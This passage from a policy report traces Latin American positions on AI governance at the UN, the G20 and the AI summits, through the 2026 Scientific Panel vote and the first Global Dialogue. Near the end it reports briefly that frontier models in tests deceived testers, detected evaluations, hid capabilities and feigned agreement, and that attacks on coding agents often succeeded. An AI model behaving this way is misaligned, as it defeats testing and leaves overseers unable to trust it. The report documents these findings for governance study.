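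He also mentioned other places where governments discuss AI, including BRICS, a Chinese proposal for a cooperation organisation focused on developing countries, and the Global Partnership on AI, which grew out of the G7. He said none of them "can replace the universality of the United Nations". In these reports he did not mention the Bletchley process, although Brazil had taken part in its first meeting and the New Delhi summit was its latest.

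### "A race with no ethical boundaries"

On 22 September 2026 Lula opened the General Assembly's general debate for the tenth time. He accused a handful of technology companies of promoting "a race with no ethical boundaries" and of bypassing the UN and its Scientific Panel, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). Failing to regulate big technology companies and AI, he said, would be "an unforgivable historical omission". The headline of Brasil de Fato's *Na ONU, Lula critica bets e escala 6×1* (2026) refers instead to "techno-oligarchs" who want neoliberalism without rules.

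Of Lula's reported remarks, the one about a race comes closest to the frontier-safety debate. People who worry about catastrophic risk often argue that companies competing to build the strongest model will release it before they understand it. Lula's remark fits that argument, but by itself it meets none of the four marks, because he did not say what the race might lead to.

Lula wanted the UN to be at the centre of AI governance, but in the same speech he said that its credibility "has never been so low" (English text in Lula da Silva and Fox, 2026, *President Lula's full speech at the 81st UN General Assembly*). Two years earlier he had told the Assembly that the difficult approval of the Pact for the Future, to which the Global Digital Compact is annexed, showed how far its capacity to negotiate had weakened (United Nations, 2024, *Discurso de abertura da 79ª Assembleia Geral da ONU*).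 He would presumably answer that the UN needs reform and that invitation-only meetings exclude most of the world. This is a reasonable case for the UN's legitimacy, but it leaves open whether a body that he thinks is failing at its main task could regulate an industry that changes every few months.

### Petro and Milei

Of the Latin American presidents, Petro sounds most like he is warning of catastrophe. In September 2023 he told the General Assembly that humanity was running towards "extinction", but he was speaking about climate change and war, not AI, according to UN News' *Addicted to war, power and greed, humanity is 'killing itself'* (2023).

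Petro did discuss AI at the UN a year later, warning that, unchecked, it could destroy democracy, increase social control and worsen the climate crisis through its energy use. He also spoke of misinformation and a loss of reality. The destruction of democracy is a severe harm in the ordinary sense, so his warning meets the second mark. The source is OECD's *Colombian President Petro Warns AI Could Threaten Democracy and Environment* (2024), a short summary that an AI system wrote from press coverage, so his exact wording may have been milder or stronger.

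In 2025 Petro spoke at a summit of governments in the United Arab Emirates. According to the UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President of Colombia warns against excessive use of artificial intelligence*, he said that "the only way to fight against artificial intelligence is through creation", and called for international cooperation to ensure the survival of humanity and the planet. He described an economic threat, in which machines would produce too much, exhaust the environment and displace people on a huge scale. This was closer to a Marxist account of capitalism than to a warning about a model acting against its makers' wishes.

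In his General Assembly speech of September 2024, President Javier Milei of Argentina rejected the whole Pact for the Future, including the Global Digital Compact. He objected to the UN's agenda in general, so the speech is weaker evidence of his position on AI than it may seem. Two months later his government accepted the G20 leaders' declaration, which gave the UN a role in AI cooperation.

The clearest outright rejections of global AI governance came in speeches by US leaders and officials. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", as the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports. President Donald Trump repeated the point in the General Assembly in 2026, shortly after Lula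 spoke.

### The Security Council

Brazil and Ecuador had two-year elected seats on the Security Council when it held its first debate on AI in July 2023. Brazil's ambassador argued that AI was mainly a civilian technology and that the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, was a better place to discuss it. Ecuador's ambassador rejected the militarisation of AI and warned about autonomous weapons.

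Panama was a member of the Security Council by September 2025, when South Korea convened a debate on AI that ran over three days. South Korea asked speakers to consider generative models, decision-support systems and AI-enabled weapons, according to the United Nations' *La inteligencia artificial y la paz y la seguridad internacionales* (2025). Colombia joined the Council in January 2026, and the Council planned another discussion of AI for the day after Lula's 2026 speech.

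The Security Council deals with international peace and security, so ambassadors speaking there tend to focus on the military uses of AI. A delegate could also raise loss of control or AI-assisted biological weapons, but one who discussed only drones and targeting would still have been on topic. Brazil's position in 2023 is consistent with what Lula said later. A government that wants every state to have a seat has little reason to move AI to a body of fifteen members, five of which hold a veto.

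### Is concentration a rival to frontier risk?

Lula and Vieira said AI causes harm because a few companies control it and use it for profit or political influence, while everyone else becomes dependent on them. The Bletchley and Seoul texts attribute the harm to what the models can do, whoever owns them.

The two accounts are compatible and partly overlap. Companies that race without limits and ignore the scientific body that governments set up are more likely to release something dangerous, and a government worried about either problem would want an outsider to examine their models. Lula's 2026 complaint was only about the companies' conduct.

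The remedies can conflict, though, as they did over open-source AI in the G20 and BRICS texts. At the G7 summit in Évian in June 2026, Lula asked for greater access to AI for developing countries, in a speech mainly about organised crime and inequality (ANI, *At G7, Brazilian President calls for respect of sovereignty*, 2026). Wider access would ease concentration, but it could also add developers whose models need testing.

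Emmanuel Macron, speaking in the same debate as Lula, held both views. He wanted every region to have its own computing power and language models, and he wanted governments to be able to audit those models themselves so that they would not have to "depend on a handful of private actors", as Xinhua quotes him. He shared Lula's complaint about private concentration, and his answer included testing, or something close to the fourth mark. Lula could have asked for this too without giving up anything he had asked for since 2024. The most likely reason he did not is that he was not thinking about the models' capabilities at all, since the harms he listed in New Delhi do not depend on them.

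### Audience, selection and cost

By September 2026 Lula was running for re-election, and Trump was campaigning for his party before the midterm elections. Lula's best-known line that day was that Brazil does not fit in anyone's backyard. According to *Lula x Trump* (Pizarro, 2026), an article for the Brazilian investigative outlet Agência Pública, the line served Lula's campaign and was aimed at Trump. An attack on American technology companies suited the same purpose, so it is hard to tell how much of the passage on AI was policy and how much was campaigning.

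Press offices and news agencies influence which parts of a speech get reported. The 2024 G7 session was not public, and the hosts did not broadcast Lula's remarks. The text comes from his own office, as Verdélio (2024) reported for the public news agency. The Brazilian government's (2024) account of the trip listed his AI proposal with taxes on the super-rich. The quotations about the race come from the news agency Xinhua, which belongs to the Chinese state, and China also wants AI governance at the UN. This does not make the quotations false, but a sentence about testing models, had there been one, would have been less likely to reach the headlines than one about oligarchs.

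A speech also commits the speaker to little. Before Lula's 2026 UN address, the analyst Ricardo Leães argued that direct action would matter more than the speech in Brazil's dispute with the United States (Brasil de Fato's *Discurso de Lula na ONU não garante mudanças práticas* (2026)). On AI, the clearest test is the New Delhi summit, where Lula said that no forum could replace the UN but his government endorsed a declaration that did not mention the UN. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist quoted by Tech Policy Press, thought the declaration prepared the way for "bilateral governance between Big Tech and major states". After his speech about domination by the few who control the algorithms, Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

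## Positions in the UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact and the AI panel

Lula wanted the UN at the centre of AI governance. In 2024 and 2025, Brazil and its neighbours took part in UN negotiations on the Global Digital Compact and then on resolution 79/325, which set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. None of the four marks appears in the Compact's section on AI or in the resolution. Latin American governments mostly asked for capacity building, technology transfer and a say for every state, and many of them let the G77 and China negotiate for them. Costa Rica came closest to raising the dangers of advanced AI, and its ambassador led the talks on the panel jointly with Spain's.

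### A blank chapter on AI

The General Assembly adopted its first two resolutions on AI in 2024, both without a vote. The United States sponsored the March resolution, on safe, secure and trustworthy systems, and China sponsored the July one, on capacity building. Governments were still negotiating the American text when talks on the Compact began. The ambassadors of Zambia and Sweden, the "co-facilitators" who chaired those talks and wrote the drafts, therefore left the AI chapter of their outline empty.

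The G77's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2024), delivered on 29 February, described the talks on the resolution as "preliminary attempts" that should not pre-empt the Compact. It also called for recognition of the UN's "vital leading role" in AI governance.

The bloc had good reason to prefer the Compact as the main text, because it would cover AI alongside internet access, finance and technology transfer. An undated written input by the G77 shows that AI was a small part of its thinking. Two of the dozens of numbered paragraphs deal with AI as such, and in them the bloc proposed exploring norms and standards for using AI to speed up development. It also described "frontier technologies" as "enablers of sustainable development", but by that term it meant new technologies in general. Far more of the input is about obstacles such as sanctions, monopolies and restrictions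 on buying equipment, a subject of obvious interest to Cuba.

### What individual governments asked for

Digital Watch's *Summary of 29 February 2024 GDC consultations* (2024) is the best source for the views of individual members, which the bloc's statements do not show. It lists each request with the states that made it. Digital Watch, a digital policy observatory, also publishes AI-generated reports of the meetings, which add detail but may contain errors.

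Costa Rica and the Dominican Republic wanted AI and biotechnology "front and centre". They pointed out that no multilateral framework existed for deciding "whether and how to develop advanced technologies", or for distributing the benefits. The word "whether" is unusual, because most governments assumed that companies would build the technology and discussed how to use or share it. According to the machine-generated report in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact* (2024), Costa Rica also wanted to separate safe AI from unsafe AI. These positions are the nearest any Latin American state came to the four marks in these talks, but they don't quite meet any of them, since the two governments did not describe a severe harm or single out the most capable models.

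Other Latin American governments had different priorities. El Salvador wanted an AI governance mechanism in which developing countries would have a real role. Mexico, which is not in the G77, asked for AI whose decisions people can explain. Colombia was worried about companies that collect data in developing countries and keep the profits. Brazil raised the environmental cost of digital technology and, speaking for the Portuguese-speaking countries, the place of local languages in AI. Chile concentrated on protecting the results of an earlier UN process, the World Summit on the Information Society of 2003 and 2005, according to *Visiones de Chile esenciales para el WSIS20*, a study by the Latin American digital-rights group Derechos Digitales.

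Paraguay and the United States both called for strengthening existing institutions, and many others, including the G77, were also wary of creating new ones. In 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against the Scientific Panel's members. Paraguay's preference for existing bodies predates the Trump administration's campaign against global AI governance, which is modest evidence that Paraguay's vote was not only meant to support Washington.

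Two weeks earlier, on 12 February, Brazil had backed an international scientific body or forum to build consensus on digital technologies, including AI, and to advise on their social and economic effects, according to Digital Watch's *First round of informal consultations with member states, observers and stakeholders* (2024). Brazil was also worried about jobs. The Secretary-General's advisory body on AI was working on similar ideas for a scientific panel, so Brazil was an early supporter of the idea but not necessarily its source.

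### What survived in the Compact

The co-facilitators circulated a first full draft around the start of April 2024. The G77 objected to the draft's "excessive caveating" of technology transfer with the words "voluntary" and "on mutually agreed terms", which it called unacceptable. By 16 May it was more satisfied, and noted that a shorter revision included several of its points. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* reflects these requests only in part.

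| Request | Made by | Adopted text |
|---|---|---|
| A "leading role" for the UN in AI governance | G77 and China | "An important role" |
| Fewer conditions on technology transfer | G77 and China | "Voluntary" is gone; "on mutually agreed terms" appears four times |
| Action against sanctions | G77 and China | Nothing in the commitments |
| Attention to jobs and the environment | Brazil; G77 on jobs | A clause on both in the AI section |
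| An international scientific body | Brazil | The Scientific Panel |
| A way to decide whether to develop advanced technologies | Costa Rica, Dominican Republic | Nothing so specific; a Global Dialogue on governance |
| A UN advisory service on digital human rights | Costa Rica, Dominican Republic | Acknowledged, with voluntary funding |
| A fair share of the benefits from data | Colombia | A topic for a UN working group |

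The Compact reflected the inequality framing more than the G20 texts did under Brazil's presidency. Member states agreed that governments would have to address "existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power" for everyone to share fairly in the digital economy. Nine days before the Assembly adopted the Compact, the G20's digital ministers had kept the word "concentration" out of their paragraphs on AI. The United States accepted both texts, so it was willing to accept the idea as one of many principles.

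The AI section has none of the four marks. Governments called for a "risk-based approach" but mentioned no class of powerful models. They were concerned with risks to sustainable development and to "the well-being and rights of individuals". They promised "robust human oversight", which does not count as a mark by itself. In the preamble they recognised "new risks for humanity, some of which are not yet fully known", but this phrase covers emerging technologies of every kind and names no harm. Testing appears only as one stage in the life cycle of digital technologies in general.

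Governments also committed to developing and sharing open AI models, a position they had in common with the G20 ministers and later the BRICS leaders. The governments said these models should be safe and secure but did not explain how.

### Argentina and the limits of consensus

The Assembly adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad agreement on peace, development and UN reform. It did so without a vote, Euronews (2024) reported, but more than ten states had objected to a draft that the co-facilitators hoped would be final, according to the Friedrich Naumann Foundation's *Global Digital Compact adopted by UN Member States* (2024). Russia also tried to amend the Pact on the day of its adoption, and Nicaragua co-sponsored the amendment.

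Argentina's objection was the clearest in the region. Two days after the compact was adopted, President Milei told the Assembly that his government rejected the whole package. But if the machine-generated report is right, the Argentine delegate had aligned with the G77 in February, two months after Milei took office, and called for strong regulatory frameworks for digital technology. Either the government's position changed or the diplomats in New York were still working from older instructions.

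The Compact contained no frontier-safety language for Milei to reject. The Assembly had already adopted it without a vote when he dissented, so his dissent did not change the text and Argentina cast no vote against it.

### Costa Rica and Spain write the terms

The Compact committed states to the panel and the dialogue but left the details open. In November 2024 the Assembly's president appointed the ambassadors of Costa Rica and Spain, Maritza Chan Valverde and Héctor José Gómez Hernández, to settle them, as Spain's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reports in *Spain and Costa Rica will act as co-facilitators in the consultations*. The Compact had asked for one co-facilitator from a developing country and one from a developed one. The two ambassadors chose the starting point, but they had to produce wording that 193 governments would accept, so their drafts are poor evidence of Costa Rica's national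 position.

On 28 February 2025 they published the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities*. They proposed that independent experts assess the "opportunities, capabilities, impacts and risks" of AI at least once a year. The panel would also look for emerging developments and offer "early warnings on rapidly evolving AI technologies". They presented capability assessments as a requirement of the Compact, although the Compact mentions only impact, risk and opportunity. A panel with an explicit duty to study capabilities would find it hard to avoid the most powerful models.

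The G77 and China, for which Iraq spoke and Kenya negotiated, asked instead for a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In its statement of 19 February 2025, the bloc proposed a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by states, and working groups of independent scientists. It listed five possible topics under opportunities, including the mapping of current capabilities, and one under risks, "Potential risks of emerging systems". It also wanted annual reports on "AI capabilities, risks, and policy gaps".

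A month later the bloc hardened its position. In its statement of 14 March it "strongly rejects" a selection committee for the experts. It asked for fellowships to train scientists from the Global South, following the IPCC's example, and for full transparency about finances. It wanted the Global Dialogue to have one track for governments to discuss regulation and another for companies, academics and civil society. It opposed moving the Dialogue to a different city each year because that would make it harder for developing countries to take part.

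The first draft, on 19 March, tried to satisfy both sides by proposing two committees. According to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), the Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts to run the work, and the Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) quotes the draft's mandate, which still included the word "capabilities". The paper recommended a different structure, including a council of 40 member states, to combine scientific rigour with political legitimacy.

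Three revisions followed by 24 June. On 17 July the co-facilitators sent out a fourth under a "silence procedure", in which a text stands unless a government objects before a deadline. *Letter from the Co-Facilitators* (Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández, 2025) set that deadline at 1 p.m. the next day. A government probably objected, because *AI governance cooperation* (2025) lists a fifth revision dated 1 August. No public record shows which government it was.

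### From the June draft to resolution 79/325

By June the two committees had become a single panel. Some of the remaining changes between the UN General Assembly draft of 24 June and the version adopted on 26 August altered what the bodies could do, although they look small.

| Subject | Draft, 24 June 2025 | Resolution, 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 40 experts for three years | The same |
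| Nominations | "Due consideration" to names from member states and from others | "Due consideration" to names from member states; others are not mentioned |
| Limit on candidates | Two per nationality | Two per nationality or affiliation |
| Developing countries | Geographic balance; one of two co-chairs | The same, and candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development" |
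| Funding | Existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, made public | The same |
| Military AI | Outside the resolution | Outside the resolution and the work of both bodies |
| Follow-up | Negotiations on a "Resolution on AI governance" | Consultations on "common understandings" |

The change on nominations favoured governments, as the G77 had wanted, although the Secretary-General would still hold an open call and draw up the list. The limit on affiliation stops a single company or university from supplying a large share of the members. Neither version guarantees developing countries a set number of seats.

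The G77 won little on funding beyond its demand for transparency. The Secretary-General must support both bodies "within existing resources", and travel money for participants from poorer countries depends on donors. Negotiators dropped the fellowships and the panel's power to commission new studies for developing countries. The Dialogue will alternate between Geneva and New York despite the bloc's objection.

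The new wording on military AI extends the resolution's limit to the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. The panel could still study a criminal group that uses a civilian model to design a pathogen, but not an army's targeting software. This made the text narrower than the policy of Costa Rica, whose ambassador was steering the panel talks. Costa Rica had wanted governments to treat civilian and military AI together. In a speech soon after the Compact's adoption, it called for frameworks covering both that would regulate "autonomous systems with transformative capabilities". In April 2025, during the panel talks, Costa Rica (2025) told a UN disarmament meeting that AI's challenges to international security extended "far beyond military applications".

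The follow-up provisions weakened the most between the June draft and the adopted text. Under the draft, two new co-facilitators would have led negotiations on an AI governance resolution, to be ready before the Assembly reviews the Compact at the session that opens in September 2027. Under the adopted text, the chairs of the 2027 Dialogue will instead consult governments on "priority areas". This commitment is weaker than the "policy recommendations" and "shared governance frameworks" the G77 had requested in March.

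The resolution has none of the four marks. The word "risks" occurs once, in the panel's mandate, between "opportunities" and "impacts". The word "capabilities" had been dropped by June, along with the early warnings and horizon scanning in the February paper. The panel may only analyse existing research, and its output is one annual summary report with thematic briefs. Nobody has explained the cuts. The simplest explanation is that negotiators returned to the Compact's wording, which every government had already accepted. The G77 had asked for reports on capabilities, so there is no reason to think that Latin American governments wanted the word removed.

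The Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. The United States had demanded a recorded vote that morning on a text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, but not on this one, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Iraq, speaking for the G77, named capacity building as "first and foremost" among the bloc's core priorities. Argentina and Paraguay still belonged to the bloc, so Iraq was formally speaking for them too, though a bloc statement may not closely reflect each member's position.

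### Brazil at the launch of the Dialogue

On 25 September 2025 the Assembly's president held a meeting to launch the Global Dialogue. Norberto Moretti, Brazil's deputy ambassador, was pleased that governments had agreed "despite challenging circumstances" and thanked Costa Rica, Spain, Iraq and Kenya. In his speech, published by Brazil's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he presented the BRICS leaders' July statement as a model and invited every UN member to endorse it.

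Moretti mentioned a danger only once, when he said that ethical principles and "regulatory guardrails" should help AI promote innovation and welfare "while avoiding dissension or new forms of structural dependency". The BRICS leaders had warned in nearly the same words about "technological dependence", but they were discussing AGI. Moretti did not mention AGI or any other powerful system, so the speech has none of the four marks. A country can come to depend on foreign suppliers even for ordinary software, and the guardrails he described were partly meant to prevent such dependence. He wanted the Assembly to turn next to voluntary financing for capacity building.

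He also said that the Dialogue had put the UN at the core of AI governance. That overstates what governments had agreed. In 2024 they gave the UN an important role, and in 2025 they gave it a forum that meets for up to two days a year.

Brazil's preference for the UN has wide support in the region, but the reasons differ. In a later UN review of the information-society summits, Cuba asked for a fund and an intergovernmental space where all states could submit their priorities, according to inputs collected by the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA). Costa Rica's input called for responsible governance of AI and for financing that reflects the gap between rich and poor countries. CADE's *Mexico's WSIS+20 input backs permanent IGF and rights-based digital policy* reports that Mexico endorsed the Compact's approach to AI and proposed an AI research programme. Cuba wanted states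 in charge, while Mexico put more weight on human rights and protections for journalists and activists.

### The UN against the summits

Supporters of the UN can point out that the guest lists at Bletchley and Seoul probably left out most of Latin America, whereas Honduras and Bolivia have the same right to speak and object at the UN as the United States. Data Privacy Brasil's *The Participation Challenge Facing the UN Global Dialogue on AI* argues that for many people in the Global South, the UN is one of the only places where they can help write the rules. By contrast, it associates the AI summits with national rivalry and corporate concentration. It also criticises the online consultations for the Dialogue, so it does not assume that universal membership guarantees openness.

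The UN's agenda is also broader. A government that cares about jobs, indigenous languages or affordable computing power can get them into a UN text, as Brazil did. It has less reason to put effort into a meeting where another country has already chosen the subject.

People worried about frontier AI also have a reason to support the panel and the Dialogue. No standing body carries plans from one summit to the next, so the Seoul ministers' plan for proposals on risk thresholds lapsed in Paris. The panel and the Dialogue have a mandate that does not change with the host, at least until the Assembly reviews it. Severe harms would also reach the states left out of the summits, so those states have as good a claim to be heard about those harms as the states that attended.

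The main objection to the UN process is that 193 governments move slowly. Talks on the Compact opened in February 2024, and the first Global Dialogue met 29 months later, in July 2026. In that time there were three AI summits and several generations of models. A panel that summarises published research once a year will often describe systems that developers have already replaced.

Universal membership may also weaken the wording, because every government can press for changes and a consensus text tends to keep only what nobody minds. What happened to the early warnings and the AI governance resolution fits this explanation. The summits are a poor comparison, however, because the Paris and New Delhi texts have no marks either, even though governments signed them as guests without needing the agreement of all 193 UN members. Frontier-safety language has appeared at summits whose hosts wanted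 it. Nobody at the UN seems to have pushed for it as hard, and the G77's single line on "emerging systems" was never likely to produce it.

The G77 did not get a plenary of states modeled on the IPCC's, and that defeat may turn out to help. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line, and a similar plenary could have softened any finding about dangerous models or the companies and countries that build them. The European Union had insisted on scientific independence, and the panel's 40 experts serve in a personal capacity. Their mandate covers "risks" without saying which, and one of their two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio, led the International AI Safety Report. The panel can therefore write about loss of control even though no Latin American government asked it to.

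## The 2026 vote on the Scientific Panel and the first Global Dialogue

No Latin American government asked for a vote when the General Assembly created the Scientific Panel in August 2025. The United States requested one on 12 February 2026, when the Assembly had to approve the panel's 40 experts. The Assembly approved them by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining.

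### The American objection

The US delegate called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations. She wanted the UN to keep to peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition between countries. In the UN's account, she did not criticise any of the 40 experts or dispute that AI could be dangerous.

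Neither body has any power to regulate, so the objection makes more sense as a prediction that UN reports on risk will lead to UN rules. Five months later Secretary-General António Guterres did ask governments for common standards for frontier systems. When the Dialogue opened in July, the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, answered the point about the mandate by arguing that the UN Charter commits members to cooperate on economic, social, cultural and humanitarian problems, and that AI is one.

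Uruguay's delegate, speaking for the G77 and China, regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter" and repeated the bloc's demand for international frameworks that include developing countries fairly. Mexico's delegate praised the "solid balance" of disciplines and regions on the list and regretted that anyone had asked for a vote on it as a whole. Spain's delegate also spoke for Costa Rica, because the two countries had led the negotiations on the resolution, and quoted his prime minister's remark that AI "may be unstoppable, but it cannot be ungovernable". None of these speakers named a particular danger from AI, though they had little reason to in a debate on appointments.

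### How the nineteen states voted

The UN's account lists the states that voted against or abstained, but not the 117 that voted in favour. Of the Assembly's 193 members, 121 voted and 72 did not. Every Latin American state except Paraguay therefore either voted in favour or did not vote.

| State | Vote on 12 February 2026 | Part in the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Paraguay | Against | No statement in the UN's account |
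| Uruguay | Very probably in favour | Spoke for the G77 and China |
| Mexico | Very probably in favour | Praised the list |
| El Salvador | Very probably in favour | Welcomed the appointments as co-chair of the Dialogue |
| Costa Rica | Very probably in favour | Spain spoke for both countries |
| Argentina, Bolivia, Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Cuba, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, Guatemala, Honduras, Nicaragua, Panama, Peru, Venezuela | In favour or no vote | No national statement in the UN's account |

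Argentina is the most interesting of the fourteen states in the last row. President Milei had rejected the Global Digital Compact, which led to the panel, and the vote requested by the United States gave his government a chance to oppose the panel on the record. Argentina neither voted nor abstained. Its diplomats may have stayed out of the vote to keep their distance, but a state can also be absent because its delegate was out of the room or because it lost its vote by owing the UN two full years of contributions.

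### Paraguay's reasons

Paraguay does not appear to have explained its vote. It had let the Assembly create the panel by consensus six months earlier, so either its position hardened or the American request forced it to reveal an objection it had not voiced.

Paraguay's vote may have reflected the preference for existing institutions that it expressed in the Compact talks in February 2024. Later in February 2026, it endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, which fits that preference because it discusses international cooperation on AI without mentioning the UN. Paraguay may also have wanted to show solidarity with Washington. Israel, South Korea and Australia, also American allies, did not follow Washington and joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

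Paraguay was not generally hostile to international texts on AI. In September 2026 its Chamber of Deputies hosted a regional meeting at which 35 countries approved guidelines on the ethical and inclusive use of AI, according to La Nación's *Resolución de Asunción* (2026). The organisers wanted to prevent technological gaps in Latin America and the Caribbean. A meeting hosted by the legislature is weak evidence of the foreign ministry's views, but Paraguayan politicians were evidently familiar with the subject of inequality. Nothing suggests that Paraguay voted as it did because it thought the dangers of AI were exaggerated.

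### What governments were voting on

The Assembly was choosing members for a panel that already existed. A government could vote yes because it liked one candidate, because the G77 supported the panel or because it wanted independent research. Ukraine abstained over one Russian nominee's links to a state-owned bank, not over AI risk.

The supporters also wanted different things from the experts. China asked the panel to make capacity building a "core issue", while the United Kingdom wanted it to publish its procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. Governments could vote yes for different reasons, such as worry about biological weapons or a desire for cheaper computing power.

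The vote is better evidence of governments' views on the UN's role than of their views on AI risks. After the United States objected, voting yes meant publicly choosing to let the UN continue assessing AI, so the vote separated governments more clearly than the consensus of August 2025 had. It did not require them to say which risks the panel should focus on. A resolution on testing frontier models would have, but nobody proposed one.

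### What Latin American delegations asked the panel for

Bengio and his co-chair, the journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate Maria Ressa, briefed the Assembly on 19 June 2026, and governments responded with requests and questions. The United Nations' transcript, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, is machine-made and relies on interpreters for the speeches in Spanish, so quotations from it may be slightly inaccurate.

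Uruguay's delegate again spoke for the G77 and China. She asked how the panel would help ensure fair access to technology and infrastructure, how new kinds of financing could work, and how to overcome intellectual property barriers. She also asked whether the first report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations". Bengio replied that the panel makes no recommendations, because that would quickly politicise it. Choosing policies was a task for governments in the Global Dialogue. The bloc could therefore get evidence about unequal access from the panel, but would have to negotiate for money and technology elsewhere.

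Brazil's delegate called the UN the "most legitimate, inclusive, and appropriate forum" for AI and warned against fragmented governance. The delegate wanted technical standards that let different systems work together, calling them an "economic necessity" for developing countries. Brazil stressed the dangers of deepfakes, biased algorithms and organised manipulation, which are similar to the harms Lula had listed in New Delhi four months earlier. It described the defence of democracy as among the most urgent priorities.

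Costa Rica's delegate reported on a regional dialogue the country had led a few weeks earlier. The dialogue's central message was that Latin America and the Caribbean must not be "mere users, markets, data sources, or testing grounds" for technology from elsewhere. The delegate asked the panel to study AI's unequal effects and the preservation of languages and cultures. In 2024 Costa Rica had wanted governments to consider whether to develop advanced technologies at all, but the June statement did not return to that question. The closest it came was the line that AI must "enhance human capacities, not subjugate them", which could refer equally to exploitation by employers or to loss of control over AI systems.

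El Salvador's delegate spoke mainly about how the panel and the Dialogue would support each other.

None of these statements has any of the four marks. Other delegations did raise advanced systems. Russia asked how to keep human oversight when models help to build their successors. Algeria's delegate mentioned experts' warnings about systems that are "too powerful and too autonomous". Uganda's delegate said that developing countries lack the basic scientific infrastructure to evaluate advanced AI. Kenya's delegate said that independent oversight mattered more as models became more powerful.

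Uganda and Kenya first aligned themselves with Uruguay's statement for the G77. Both were concerned about poverty, but they also raised the evaluation of powerful models. Uganda presented this as a matter of inequality, since rich countries can test these systems and poor ones cannot. Brazil or Costa Rica could have made the same argument without changing the rest of their speeches.

### The panel's Latin American members

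The Secretary-General chose the 40 experts from more than 2,600 candidates, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. At least two are Latin American:

- Loreto Bravo, a Chilean computer scientist, presented the findings on AI's economic effects to the Global Dialogue.
- Teresa Ludermir is a Brazilian computer scientist who works on neural networks. In June, Brazil's delegate praised a Brazilian member as "a leading expert on responsible AI" who embodied the country's broader approach. The transcript garbles the name, but the delegate almost certainly meant Ludermir.

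Both serve in a personal capacity, so their views are not evidence of Chilean or Brazilian policy, although Brazil's delegate clearly thought Ludermir's appointment suited the government.

### How the first report treats frontier risk

The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after the vote, and plans its first full annual report for 2027. Its members worked in seven groups on subjects from the science of AI to child safety. IISD, a Canadian think tank, summarised the report as warning that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. The Paraguayan newspaper Última Hora led with the finding that systems are becoming "increasingly autonomous".

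The experts presented the report at the Dialogue on 6 July, and their account appears in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*. Bengio told the delegates that no technical method can yet guarantee that an AI system will obey its instructions, social norms or the law. He said that in tests, frontier models had deceived people, recognised that they were being tested, hidden their capabilities and pretended to agree with the tester. This makes testing less reliable, because good behaviour in a test may not carry over to real use.

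The group on AI science reported that safety checks depend on what developers choose to reveal, and that there are no independent standards for verifying them. The security group listed loss of control and deception among the unsolved problems of making AI behave as intended. It also cited studies in which attacks on AI coding agents, which write and run software on their own, succeeded up to 84% of the time. Ressa described a frontier model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. An attacker could use the same ability to break into the software that runs hospitals or banks.

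The experts gave inequality as much attention. Bravo argued that access to AI does not guarantee benefit, because countries may get the tools and remain "dependent on systems they cannot fully inspect". She also reported that a few actors dominate chips, cloud computing and the training of frontier models, which supports Brazil's complaint about concentration. She added that most of the economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and English-speaking settings, so it may reveal little about informal work in Lima or Tegucigalpa. Her group did not conclude that AI will cause mass unemployment.

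The experts linked inequality to frontier risk. The security group found that the risks fall disproportionately on the Global South, which relies heavily on foreign software and has few means of limiting the damage. Scarce local data also make it harder to predict how a model will fail there. Ressa told the ministers that most of their countries "cannot yet test these systems", audit them or govern them on their own terms.

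The report is a consensus among scientists, and Ressa called it "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". According to the co-chairs' June briefing, each member could review the final text and have a disagreement noted at the end, but no one recorded a disagreement. The Latin American members therefore accepted the findings on loss of control. Their governments can now cite a UN document on the subject instead of relying on a British or American one.

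### El Salvador and the first Global Dialogue

Egriselda López, El Salvador's ambassador to the UN, co-chaired the first Global Dialogue with Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. They began consultations in January 2026, and the meeting took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that 163 countries sent delegations and more than 60 ministers attended.

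One of the four thematic discussions was on "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", subtitled "interoperability and compatibility of approaches", according to eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The subtitle refers to making countries' rules compatible, so a delegate could take part without discussing dangerous capabilities. The other discussions were on AI's opportunities and implications, the divides between countries, and human rights.

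In her opening speech, López called for balance between innovation and responsibility and between opportunity and risk, but she named no specific risk. She stressed that taking part effectively "requires much more than just being here in a room" and that countries need skills, infrastructure, money and institutions to do it. She was speaking for the process as co-chair, so the speech is weak evidence of El Salvador's own policy.

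A speaker from the Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to the region's governments, also spoke about sovereignty the next day. According to the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, she described technological sovereignty as keeping the capacity to govern data, infrastructure and AI in the public interest, with countries coordinating rather than "doing everything alone". She proposed combining public and private finance to extend internet connections to poor areas.

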